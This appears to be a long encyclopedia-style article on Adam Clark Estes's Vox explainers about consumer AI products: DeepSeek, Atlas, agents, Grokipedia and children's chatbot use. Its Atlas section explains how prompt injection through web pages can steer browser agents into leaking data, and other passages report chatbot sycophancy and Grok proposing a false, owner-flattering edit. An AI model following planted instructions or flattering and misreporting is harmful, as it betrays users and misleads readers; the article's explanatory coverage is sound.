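# Adam Clark Estes's Vox explainers on consumer generative AI products

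## Adam Clark Estes's work at Vox and the products it explains

Adam Clark Estes is a senior technology correspondent at Vox, an American news site that began publishing in 2014. His work there includes articles on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. He writes for people who use these products but don't build them. Some of the articles cover chatbots, which are AI systems that people converse with. One example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Other articles cover products that companies have since built with the same technology, including a web browser, an encyclopedia and programs that operate a computer for its owner.

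AI is only part of his beat. The *Adam Clark Estes* page at the Benton Institute, an American nonprofit that follows internet policy, lists older pieces on the satellite broadband service Starlink and on whether the internet would hold up in the first weeks of the pandemic. Going by Vox's *Technology* page, in late 2025 he was also writing about buy-now-pay-later loans, people who give up their smartphones, and a month he spent without podcasts. On AI he calls himself "a casual user and a curious one". His accounts of using a product are therefore first-hand, but his explanations of how it works mostly relay what engineers, academics and the companies told him or published.

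### What Vox means by explaining

When Vox launched, the Columbia Journalism Review described explanatory journalism as journalism that "seeks to contextualize the news cycle" (*A site that meets all your news needs*, 2014). Vox would report its own stories and also provide background on stories that other outlets had broken. In a journalism award entry, Vox (2016) explained that anyone can find out who, what, when and where with a Google search, so readers need help with why. Its first rule for writers was "Never underestimate the reader's intelligence, nor overestimate her knowledge."

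On its current *About Us* page, Vox also promises to read the studies, talk to experts and be "clear about our views". These are all Vox's descriptions of itself, so they show what the site is trying to do but not whether it succeeds. The promise about views matters for Estes's readers because a Vox explainer can argue a case, and his often do, sometimes starting in the headline.

Vox's parent company, Vox Media, has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, which makes several of the products Estes covers. He disclosed the agreement in a January 2025 article and stated that the reporting remains editorially independent. His headlines don't appear lenient toward the company, and one has the subheading "OpenAI still isn't doing enough to protect young people."

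### The articles

At least five of his Vox articles deal with particular AI products. The earliest, *DeepSeek is bad for Silicon Valley* (2025), appeared in the last week of January and covers the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and its underlying model, DeepSeek-R1. Three more followed that autumn. "We shouldn't let kids be friends with ChatGPT" is about young users' safety, and "ChatGPT's new mission is to fix the broken web", from October, is about OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. *Elon Musk created a Wikipedia competitor. What could go wrong?* (2025), dated 30 October, is about Grokipedia, Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. Vox has also run it under the headline "Elon Musk made his own Wikipedia". *AI agents could change your life* (2026), published on 5 February, covers Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source program OpenClaw. Estes has also written about AI and jobs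 ("Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs") and the AI industry's finances ("Don't get too excited about AI's downfall").

The DeepSeek article is typical of Estes's method. The big news that week was that technology stocks had lost nearly $1 trillion in value after R1 came out, but Estes starts with his own annoyance at paywalls. Unlimited use of o1, the OpenAI model that R1 was supposed to match, cost $200 a month, while DeepSeek's chatbot was free. He tried it and found that it worked much like other chatbots but more slowly, though it showed its reasoning as it went.

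Estes is careful about the term "open source", which many people were applying to R1. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but not its training data or code, so R1 is an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own machines, but outsiders can't simply repeat the training to see how the company did it.

The cost comparison is weaker. DeepSeek said that training V3, R1's predecessor, cost $5.6 million and took 55 days on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. Estes compares this with the billions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had collectively spent on training. But that total covers many models, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the use of equipment for one. He also compares it with outside estimates of $100 million to $640 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, which is a fairer comparison and still leaves a very large gap.

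Estes reports that DeepSeek keeps American users' data on servers in China, where the government could access it. He quotes Sean O'Brien of the Yale Privacy Lab, who had analysed the app's network traffic and thought it no worse for privacy than most mainstream apps: "It's just a question of who's doing the spying." O'Brien's comparison is a reasonable correction to that week's alarm, though it offers little reassurance to someone choosing an app.

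### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot in these articles runs on a large language model, a program that predicts what text comes next. It works in tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a stretch of text. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Repeating this across a large part of the internet makes the predictions very good. Reason's *Welcoming Our New Chatbot Overlords*, an article from ChatGPT's first months, put the training material at around half a trillion words and the number of weights at 175 billion.

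Estes describes the weights as "the data that allows the model to generate content". This is a little loose, because a reader could take it to mean a store of facts that the chatbot consults. The weights are the numbers that result from repeated adjustment during training, and nobody can open them and find a line giving someone's birth year.

To answer a question, the model treats the question as the text so far. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one (usually with some randomness, which is why the same question can get different answers), adds it to the text, and starts again. If the question is *q* and the answer consists of tokens *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

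P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *q*, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

where each factor is the chance of one token given everything before it. No term in this product stands for truth. A true sentence comes out more often than a false one only to the extent that training has made it more probable.

A model with only this training is bad at conversation. If someone asks it a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a list on a web page would. Developers therefore train it further, and Wikipedia's *ChatGPT* (2023) names the two techniques that OpenAI used. In supervised learning, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, people compare several answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second program learns to predict those preferences, and its scores are used to train the chatbot to give answers that people like. This mostly helps,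 but people can prefer an answer because it sounds confident, particularly when they can't quickly check it.

The last component is web search. ChatGPT's original training text ended in September 2021, and it had no later information to draw on until OpenAI let it browse. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI withdrew the first version of browsing after finding that it got around paywalls and privacy settings, then released a second. The product runs a query and adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question. The model then continues from the combined text, without being retrained. The answer can be up to date, but it can also repeat errors from those pages.

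### One question, worked through

In the spring of 2023, Wikipedia illustrated its ChatGPT article with a deliberately odd question about whether Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001, was killed in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but it gave his age at the time of the protests as 23, when he was 22.

The "no" was easy for the model, because its training text must have contained many sentences in which Wales is alive after 1989 and very few that connect him with Beijing. But probably no sentence stated his age during the Tiananmen protests, so the model had to produce a number that fitted. Nobody can say for certain where 23 came from, but the likely source is 1989 minus 1966, the year Wales was born. His birthday is in August, so he was still 22 when the army cleared the square in June. Either age makes a fluent sentence, and nothing in the wording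 would show a reader that the "no" was reliable and the age was not. A false statement that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination, and most are small, plausible, and next to something true, as this one was.

Would web search have fixed it? Perhaps not. A search would have turned up Wales's date of birth, but the model would still have had to do the subtraction properly. What helps more here is the kind of model that Estes tried in January 2025, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Once "August 1966" and "June 1989" are both on the page, 22 becomes the likely continuation. (DeepSeek's own app would have been an unlucky choice for this particular question. Estes notes that it gives no information about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because the company abides by Chinese censorship law. What a chatbot leaves out can be its maker's decision and have nothing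 to do with prediction.)

### How often models guess

A chatbot can also reply that it doesn't know, and models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm whose rankings Estes used to place R1 just behind o1, measures this with a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. The firm calculates the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it didn't answer correctly.

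The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which can mislead because the percentage leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 60% would not mean that 60% of a model's answers are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model faces 100 questions and answers 70 correctly. At a rate of 60%, it answers 18 of the remaining 30 wrongly and declines the other 12. At a rate of 10%, it answers only three wrongly.

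The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score of zero. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and guessed wrong on 60% of the rest would give three false answers, fewer than the six from a model that got 40 right and guessed wrong on only 10% of the rest. The rate does help a user judge how much to trust a confident reply on an obscure point. The fact that a model answered at all is some evidence that the answer is right if its rate is low, but much weaker evidence if its rate is high.

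### When the output is an action

A chatbot's user can check a statement before acting on it. AI agents remove some of that protection. An agent runs on the same sort of model, but some of the text it produces consists of commands, such as to open a file or log in to an account, which other software carries out before returning the result. In *AI Agents Could Change Your Life*, Estes writes that to get much out of an agent, you have to give it access to your accounts and possibly your whole computer.

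Much of the article is about Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another. Within days of its launch, agents were founding religions and proposing languages that humans couldn't read, and some people saw this as the start of a revolt. Estes explains that people built the agents and gave them instructions, and that the underlying models had learned from science fiction and from Reddit, the forum Moltbook resembles, so they produced posts that fit the setting. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, also found that humans could post while posing as agents, with no way for anyone to tell.

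Nagli also found a worse problem. The site's database was open to anyone, which exposed thousands of email addresses and would have let an intruder take over the whole site. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped him find the hole, which has since been closed. Estes concludes that the people behind the agents are what we should worry about. This is convincing for Moltbook but less so as a general rule, because he also worries in the same article that an agent might delete your family photos, which could happen without anyone meaning harm.

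Estes advises leaving OpenClaw to hobbyists who accept the risk and own a second computer to run it on. He was more hopeful about Cowork, then an early preview for subscribers paying at least $17 a month, and had just begun using it himself. Cat Wu, the product lead for Claude Code, told him that Cowork copies users' files so that they can recover anything an agent deletes. Those copies would restore deleted photos but couldn't take back a password an agent had shared or an email it had sent.

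## AI in the web browser, search and the phone

Estes's article on fixing "the broken web" appeared in October 2025, the month OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The article's subheading on Vox describes Atlas as "a glimpse into the future, even if it doesn't work right". OpenAI retired Atlas the following summer.

Vox's readers already knew the complaint that the web is broken. At about the same time, the site ran a podcast episode on why websites people used to love, such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, are getting worse. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), describes a narrower problem through a student who recalls switching between lecture slides and ChatGPT, and taking screenshots just to ask a question. Atlas put the chatbot and the web page in one window.

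### What Atlas could see, remember and do

Atlas looked a lot like Google's Chrome because OpenAI built it on Chromium, the open-source engine that also powers Chrome, as Axios reported in *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). When users first opened it, they signed in to ChatGPT and could import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser.

The main addition was a sidebar for asking ChatGPT about the open page. It worked much like chatbots' existing web search, except that the user chose the page. Someone reading a hotel's cancellation policy could ask whether the last free date had passed, without copying anything. Users could hide a page from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar.

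If the user allowed it, ChatGPT also kept "browser memories", key details from pages the user had visited. OpenAI's example is a request to find all the job postings someone looked at last week and summarise the trends in them. Users could view and archive these memories, and deleting browsing history also deleted the associated memories.

By default, OpenAI didn't train its models on the pages people browsed in Atlas. But if a user had allowed training on their ChatGPT conversations, that permission also covered their conversations in Atlas, including any page content they attached through the sidebar and any memories used in the chat. Such a user could leave training on browsing turned off and still give OpenAI part of a medical record to train on by asking a question about it.

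In agent mode, which paying subscribers got as a preview, ChatGPT could use websites itself. It performed one action at a time, such as clicking a button or typing in a box, and received the resulting page after each one, until it finished the task or got stuck. OpenAI suggested that website owners help by adding ARIA tags, labels in a page's code that blind people's screen readers also use to identify what each button does.

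### A hotel booking, step by step

Suppose someone asks the agent for a room in Chicago for two nights from next Friday, at less than $200 a night.

*The ChatGPT Atlas browser still feels like Googling with extra steps*, a press review, describes an agent that found nearby restaurants and had a reservation nearly ready within minutes, but for the wrong date. The reviewer had asked for "next Friday" and the agent chose this Friday. People misunderstand each other about "next Friday" too, but a good human assistant would have asked which one the reviewer meant. Writing out the date avoids the problem.

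Next the agent has to compare rooms. It could rely on a price that leaves out taxes, or pick a non-refundable room because the user never said that refunds mattered. OpenAI warned that agent mode might make mistakes on complex workflows, and the risk grows with the number of steps. If a booking takes *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, then the chance that the whole booking is right is *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps, a *p* of 99% gives 82%, and a *p* of 95% gives 36%. (These values of *p* are invented.) The formula is too pessimistic because real agents notice and correct some of their errors. It is closest to right for errors like the wrong Friday, which are hard to notice because every later page loads normally.

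If the user is logged in to the hotel's site, an agent working in that browser can act as the user, with their saved card and loyalty points. OpenAI also offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent could compare rooms but couldn't get into the account. The user might get a chance to catch mistakes at payment, because OpenAI made the agent pause on certain sensitive sites until the user was watching. But the launch post gives financial institutions as the example, so users couldn't count on a pause at a hotel site.

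If browser memories were on, ChatGPT might store the destination and dates after the booking. Those details are useful for planning the rest of the trip, but they also show when the user will be away from home.

Agent mode in Atlas could be slow. When a Consumer Reports tester asked for a table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson, Atlas displayed a warning that the mode was experimental, then worked through the booking site OpenTable on screen. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", compared his own trial to watching a first-time computer user. Both accounts describe the early version, and slowness is the kind of problem that better models fix.

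### Prompt injection

The other weakness in the booking is that the agent reads text written by strangers, such as guest reviews on a hotel page, and this is harder to fix by improving the model. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text that reads like an instruction in a page or an email, and the agent may follow it as though the user had typed it. At launch, OpenAI warned that this could lead to the theft of data from sites where the user was logged in, or to actions the user never intended.

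The difficulty arises because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which part came from the user and train the model to ignore commands in the rest. But that only makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings.

Agents also get around one of the web's older protections, the browser rule that normally stops one website from reading what another shows in the next tab. An agent can read something on one site and type it into another, just as the user could, without breaking this rule. The rule therefore doesn't protect the user if an agent follows a planted instruction to do that.

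OpenAI blocked the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, or accessing other apps and files on the computer. These limits protect the computer much better than the user's accounts, because an agent needs none of those abilities to forward an email or cancel a booking. OpenAI also reported thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and still concluded that its safeguards "will not stop every attack".

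OpenAI advised users to use logged-out mode, think about what information they gave the agent, and monitor what it did. Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing", and said he wouldn't trust any product of this kind until security researchers had tested it thoroughly. The day after the launch, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, published the fuller explanation of the defences that Willison had asked for. Having to watch the agent undercuts the product's selling point, which was that people could delegate routine work and think about something else. For the hotel, a reasonable compromise would have been for the agent to search while logged out and for the user to then log in and pay.

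### Answers in place of links

Anil Dash, a technologist and longtime blogger, would have objected to Atlas even if its agent had worked perfectly. In *ChatGPT's Atlas*, Dash (2025) called it "the first browser that actively fights against the web". When he searched for Taylor Swift's new album, ChatGPT gave him a write-up that looked like a web page but had no link to her site. He also objected that Atlas made people guess what to type, whereas the web lets them click on what they can see. He argued that users end up working as agents for OpenAI, because their browsing gives the company access to private documents and other places its software couldn't otherwise reach.

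OpenAI argued that browsers had stagnated. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the launch audience that AI was a "once-a-decade opportunity to rethink what a browser can be about", Axios reported. In an interview, Every's *Transcript*, two of the engineers behind Atlas, Ben Goodger and Darin Fisher, discussed why traditional websites will not become obsolete even if agents do most of the browsing.

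Dash is right about the default, because Atlas showed the chatbot's answer first, though ordinary results were one click away in tabs for links, images, videos and news. A site that depends on visitors gets none from a user who stops at that answer. His point about guessing what to type is weaker, since people could still enter a web address, and many find it easier to describe what they want than to look for the right menu. OpenAI partly addressed the concern about data by promising not to train on pages that block GPTBot, the program it uses to collect text from the web, even if a user opted in to training on their browsing. That promise covers only training. Memories are useful because ChatGPT keeps track of what the user has been reading, which is what bothered Dash.

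The effect of putting the answer before the links depends partly on how good the answer is, and sometimes there is hardly an answer at all. In the last week of October 2026, when some people asked Google's AI who won the 2020 presidential election, it didn't name Joe Biden and only suggested looking at the certified reports of the Federal Election Commission. When Novak (2026) asked Google about this for *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote*, the company pointed to a statement that its Gemini app answered more fully and that it was fixing the problem in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. Declining to answer is the safer mistake on an obscure point, but it can make a settled fact look doubtful. Fortunately, few voters were relying on chatbots for the US midterm elections that November. Novak reports that 8% of Americans said they were using AI to learn about the elections.

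### What replaced Atlas

OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, attributed the decision to a wider effort to cut side projects and combine the company's tools in a single desktop "super app". According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI sets Aug. 9 end date for ChatGPT Atlas*, the app includes a browser, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. People who prefer Chrome can use a ChatGPT extension there.

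Atlas had also reached far fewer people than OpenAI had planned. The launch post promised versions for Windows, iPhones and Android phones "soon", but BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* notes that it only ever ran on Macs. Mac users also had little reason to switch. At launch, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* had questioned why anyone would leave Chrome for something so similar, citing Arc, a browser whose makers spent years on new features and barely passed a million App Store downloads.

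Leaving Atlas took more work than joining it. New users could import their bookmarks, passwords and history on the first day. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI's help page on the closure, instructs users to export their bookmarks to a file themselves and to save any open tabs and useful pages from their history, because these might not transfer. It has no instructions for saved passwords. ChatGPT conversations were safe because OpenAI stores them separately. Anyone trying a new AI browser would benefit from keeping the old one up to date for a while.

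Atlas was evidently not a glimpse into the future as a separate browser, but its features may have been. In *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, Bonifacic (2026) argues that OpenAI has changed its strategy and is still in the browser market. The new app is meant to do more than Atlas did. OpenAI says it supports agents in several tasks, including using multiple tabs at once, logging in to accounts and downloading files, which Atlas's agent could not download. More access makes an agent more useful, but it also increases the harm a successful prompt injection can do.

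Phones are moving in the same direction, more slowly. In 2024 Apple promised a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could hold a conversation and use what was on the owner's phone, but in 2025 it postponed the release. In June 2026 it announced that the new Siri, built in partnership with Google, would arrive that autumn, and called it "profoundly more capable". Axios, in *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026), pointed out that Apple's rivals had moved on to agents in the meantime. Siri's new abilities include finding relevant information in the owner's texts, emails and photos. Anyone with the owner's number or email address can send them a message, so prompt injection is a concern on the phone too, and it grows more serious with each action an assistant can take without asking.

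## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, opened on 27 October 2025. xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes the articles and decides which corrections to accept. Estes's article about the site came out three days after the launch.

Estes argues in Vox that Grokipedia draws mainly on Wikipedia, adds far-right politics and conspiracy theories to certain topics, and presents the result as fact. The Week's *Grokipedia* repeats one of his examples: at launch, the site had no article on apartheid but did have a defence of "white genocide theory", the conspiracy theory that someone is plotting to wipe out white people. Estes also predicts that the errors will spread, since xAI and its competitors might train their models on the site, in which case Grokipedia "might make the rest of the web worse with it".

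### How Grok writes and edits an entry

Musk said programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) by the fact-checking journalist Bill Adair. In an interview quoted by Michigan Public (2025), Musk said the aim was to "remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add the missing context". Wikipedia's licence allows this kind of reuse as long as the new version credits the old one.

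The finished articles are labeled "fact-checked by Grok". This is a weaker check than it sounds, because Grok is a language model and can produce false statements when checking as well as when writing. A second pass may catch a wrong date, but it is less likely to catch a plausible false claim that the same model generated the first time.

Readers can't edit articles themselves, but since version 0.2 came out in November 2025, they have been able to highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grok also suggests changes, and by February 2026 its suggestions made up more than three-quarters of the total, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions, slightly less than the 70% it accepted from people. The day after the US government released a batch of files about the sex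 offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned Musk, although that batch mentioned him several times.

Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year. They argue about changes on public talk pages, and anyone can see who made each change and undo it. Wikipedia's rules forbid original research, and its editors keep a list that grades 880 frequently discussed sources, from "generally reliable" down to "blacklisted". Articles can still be wrong, but a reader who finds a mistake can fix it or at least see why other editors disagree.

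Grokipedia also has a public log of suggestions, but it has been unreliable, as DiResta and Robertson (2026) show in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. A mass rewrite in March 2026 apparently broke the links between old suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the log then showed many accepted edits as rejected. Grok had approved all ten launch-week edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. The log now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

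Around 24 April, decisions on suggested edits stopped altogether. DiResta and Robertson checked 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision from the following three months. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, went public on 12 June, but the listing was still missing from its entry. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. Anyone who found a false claim about themselves in May therefore had to wait about five months for Grok to review a correction.

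### Size, pictures and links

Estes calls Grokipedia "roughly seven times smaller" than Wikipedia, but "eight times" would have been closer. It opened with 885,279 articles, roughly 12% of the number on English Wikipedia, according to *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025). The count also understates how complete the site was for most readers, because xAI had started with popular subjects. The Wikipedia versions of those articles received about 69% of English Wikipedia's page views that October.

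The gap in article counts has since nearly closed. In August 2026 Grokipedia was still on version 0.2 but had more than six million articles, according to The Verge's *Elon Musk's attempt at an AI Wikipedia hasn't been updated in months*. English Wikipedia had over seven million in April (Quillette, 2026). Wikipedia in all its languages has 68 million. Musk had promised that Grokipedia's version 1.0 would be ten times better than the first release.

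Estes also wrote that the site had no photos and no links. He was right, or nearly right, about the photos. Gizmodo found that Grokipedia "mostly (or perhaps entirely)" lacked pictures, even on geometric subjects such as the tesseract that are hard to follow without one. "No links" is misleading, because articles had citations from the start, about twice as many as on Wikipedia. Someone who took Estes literally would think there was no way to check an entry's sources. The Daily Dot reproduced a complaint about a paragraph on ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, whose three citations all led to groups that favour tighter immigration controls. Estes probably meant that Grokipedia lacked links between articles like Wikipedia's. Gildersleve (2025) likewise describes Grokipedia as a walled garden without many of Wikipedia's interactive features.

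### What the articles copy and cite

Triedman and Mantzarlis, at Cornell Tech, downloaded 99.8% of the launch articles and compared them with Wikipedia's. They split each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and used a language model to turn every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two passages with embeddings *a* and *b*, they calculated

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

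which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. They matched each passage with the most similar one in the corresponding article, and averaged the results.

About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, but some of them also contained copied text. The entry on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's wording, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". Estes was right that Wikipedia was the main source. However, a high similarity score doesn't show that a passage is as accurate as the original, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and barely affect the score.

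Triedman and Mantzarlis also looked up the cited websites in the Wikipedia editors' list of graded sources.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The ninefold difference in the last row is the most striking, but part of it comes from length. Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite more, so each has more chances to include a bad source. The shares of citations are a fairer comparison, and they still favour Wikipedia. An obvious complaint is that Wikipedia's own editors wrote the list, and Musk thinks those editors are biased. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the test with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sites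 in the upper part of that scale received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither test covers most of the citations on either site. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, but he did this study independently.)

As Estes said they would be, the differences were larger on controversial subjects. For 2,056 subjects that Wikipedia classes as controversial, average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles, and 21.7% of Grokipedia's entries on them cited a blacklisted source. Across the whole site, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times. These were a tiny share of its tens of millions of citations, but Wikipedia cited neither site.

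### Errors in individual entries

These figures don't measure accuracy directly, because a bad source can support a true statement. Some of the best checks have come from people the entries describe. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found two articles about himself. One merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues. In the other, which was about the right man, he counted 32 errors in 5,600 words. He classed only seven as hallucinations, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never won.

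Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events and should have included some criticism of his work. He credited Grok with finding obscure material and suggested that Wikipedia's editors could use AI for this. His error count covers one biography and can't represent six million articles, though few people are better placed to check that biography.

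Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder and a longtime critic of its politics, traced several of Grokipedia's errors to bad sources. In *Grokipedia*, he writes that the system lacks the human judgment to question a source, particularly when sources conflict. Fact-checkers can err too, and PolitiFact (2025) had to correct its article on Grokipedia after wrongly accusing the site of a mistake about the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony.

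Getting a correction made can be difficult even when Grok is reviewing suggestions. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026), a New York Times reporter, found the basic facts of his biography accurate but much of the rest politically slanted and false. A volunteer then asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors and correct the article. Grok refused because the request was too vague and the only evidence was a blog by the article's subject (Savage, 2026, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*). The second objection is reasonable, since Wikipedia is also wary of people who want to rewrite their own biographies. The first is less reasonable because the request included a link to the specific errors.

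### Is Wikipedia biased?

Musk calls Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda". His breaking point, according to Prospect (2025), was apparently a sentence stating that many people had interpreted his gesture at Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration as a Nazi or fascist salute. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that left-wing activists maintain Wikipedia's biographies and "fight reasonable corrections". Jimmy Wales has called Musk's claims about the encyclopedia "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*.

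Research supports Musk's side more than Wales's reply suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study of 1,394 pairs of articles, reviews earlier work and finds that Wikipedia is fairly neutral overall but less so on politics. Many of its articles on US politics contain bias, though its direction has changed over time. One suggested cause is that Wikipedia's editors come mostly from a few social groups. In the earlier comparisons the study cites, both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings, and Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

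That sounds much milder than Estes's "far-right politics", but an average can hide a few extreme articles, and Estes was writing about certain topics. The Intercept (2025) found that Grokipedia's entry on Adolf Hitler didn't mention the Holocaust until thousands of words in. An article like that can mislead even if every sentence is true, so counting errors is a poor way to judge it. The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok* makes a similar point about entries that treat well-established events as open to interpretation.

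Even if Wikipedia is biased, Grok isn't necessarily a good remedy. Wikipedia's critics can read the arguments behind an article and join in, whereas xAI controls Grok, which both writes Grokipedia and handles complaints about it. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

### Whether the errors spread

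Other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson report that in March 2026 Ahrefs, a firm that analyses search traffic, found about 356,000 citations to it across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, about 70 times as many.

These citations come from web search, which doesn't change the model's weights. The user can open the Grokipedia page and judge it, and if Grok later corrects an error on the page, the next search can pick up the correction. Estes was worried about training, which is harder to undo. An error in the training text can affect the weights, and correcting the web page afterwards doesn't change them. The chatbot may then repeat the error without citing a source.

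Counting citations can't show whether any company has trained a model on Grokipedia, and developers rarely publish their training data in full. Training on it would be easy, because Triedman and Mantzarlis have put nearly all of the launch text online for other researchers, and anyone can download it.

They also found Grok's output feeding back into Grokipedia. The site had 1,050 citations to conversations that people held with Grok and then shared on X, Musk's social network. In one, a user asked for "some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, and Grok replied with findings it described as "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cites that conversation near the top, for the mild claim that a food contamination scandal had damaged trust in Belgian institutions. Still, this is a small example of what Estes called a "self-sustaining nuclear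 reaction of misinformation".

Others doubted from the start that Grokipedia would do much harm. Tech Policy Press compared it to Conservapedia, a conservative alternative to Wikipedia that began in 2006 and never came close to replacing it. EDMO reports that the philosopher Carolina Flores thinks people who don't support Musk are unlikely to trust or rely on the site, and that she worries more about far-right readers using it to justify what they already believe. Her argument works for people who choose to visit Grokipedia, which had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, but less well for someone who gets a ChatGPT answer based on a Grokipedia page, because that person didn't choose the source and may not look at the citation.

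## Children and ChatGPT

Estes's article "We shouldn't let kids be friends with ChatGPT" appeared on Vox around the beginning of October 2025, a few weeks before his articles on Atlas and Grokipedia. Its headline is about friendship with a chatbot, which can go wrong even if the chatbot gets every fact right. Its subheading is critical of OpenAI's safeguards. The company released its first parental controls on 29 September, when its system for estimating users' ages was still being planned.

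*Don't let Silicon Valley move fast and break children's minds* (2025) quotes Estes's earlier account of Hello Barbie, a 2015 doll with a rudimentary chatbot. Security researchers hacked the doll and showed that intruders could steal personal information or listen to children's conversations with it.

### Why a chatbot can seem like a friend

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI built its product for this use. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, but several of its features also suit it to being a companion.

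ChatGPT was trained on text that people wrote, so it replies much as a person would. Its memory feature saves details from one conversation and adds them to the model's input in later ones, so it can ask how last week's exam went. It is also available at any hour, including when most friends have gone to bed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026) describes a 15-year-old in Texas who kept asking a chatbot whether he would be okay the night before a chemistry test.

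Chatbots also tend to agree with people, because training rewards the answers people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. The industry calls this "sycophancy", and Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025) reports that it keeps users coming back, which gives companies a commercial reason to tolerate it. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025), OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that it had made ChatGPT's personality too sycophantic. The same article cites Oxford Internet Institute research that found making language models warmer also made them less reliable.

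### What the surveys measured

The best-known figure on AI companions comes from a survey of more than a thousand US teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 72% had used an AI companion, such as a Character.AI character, at least once. Just over half used one more than once a month.

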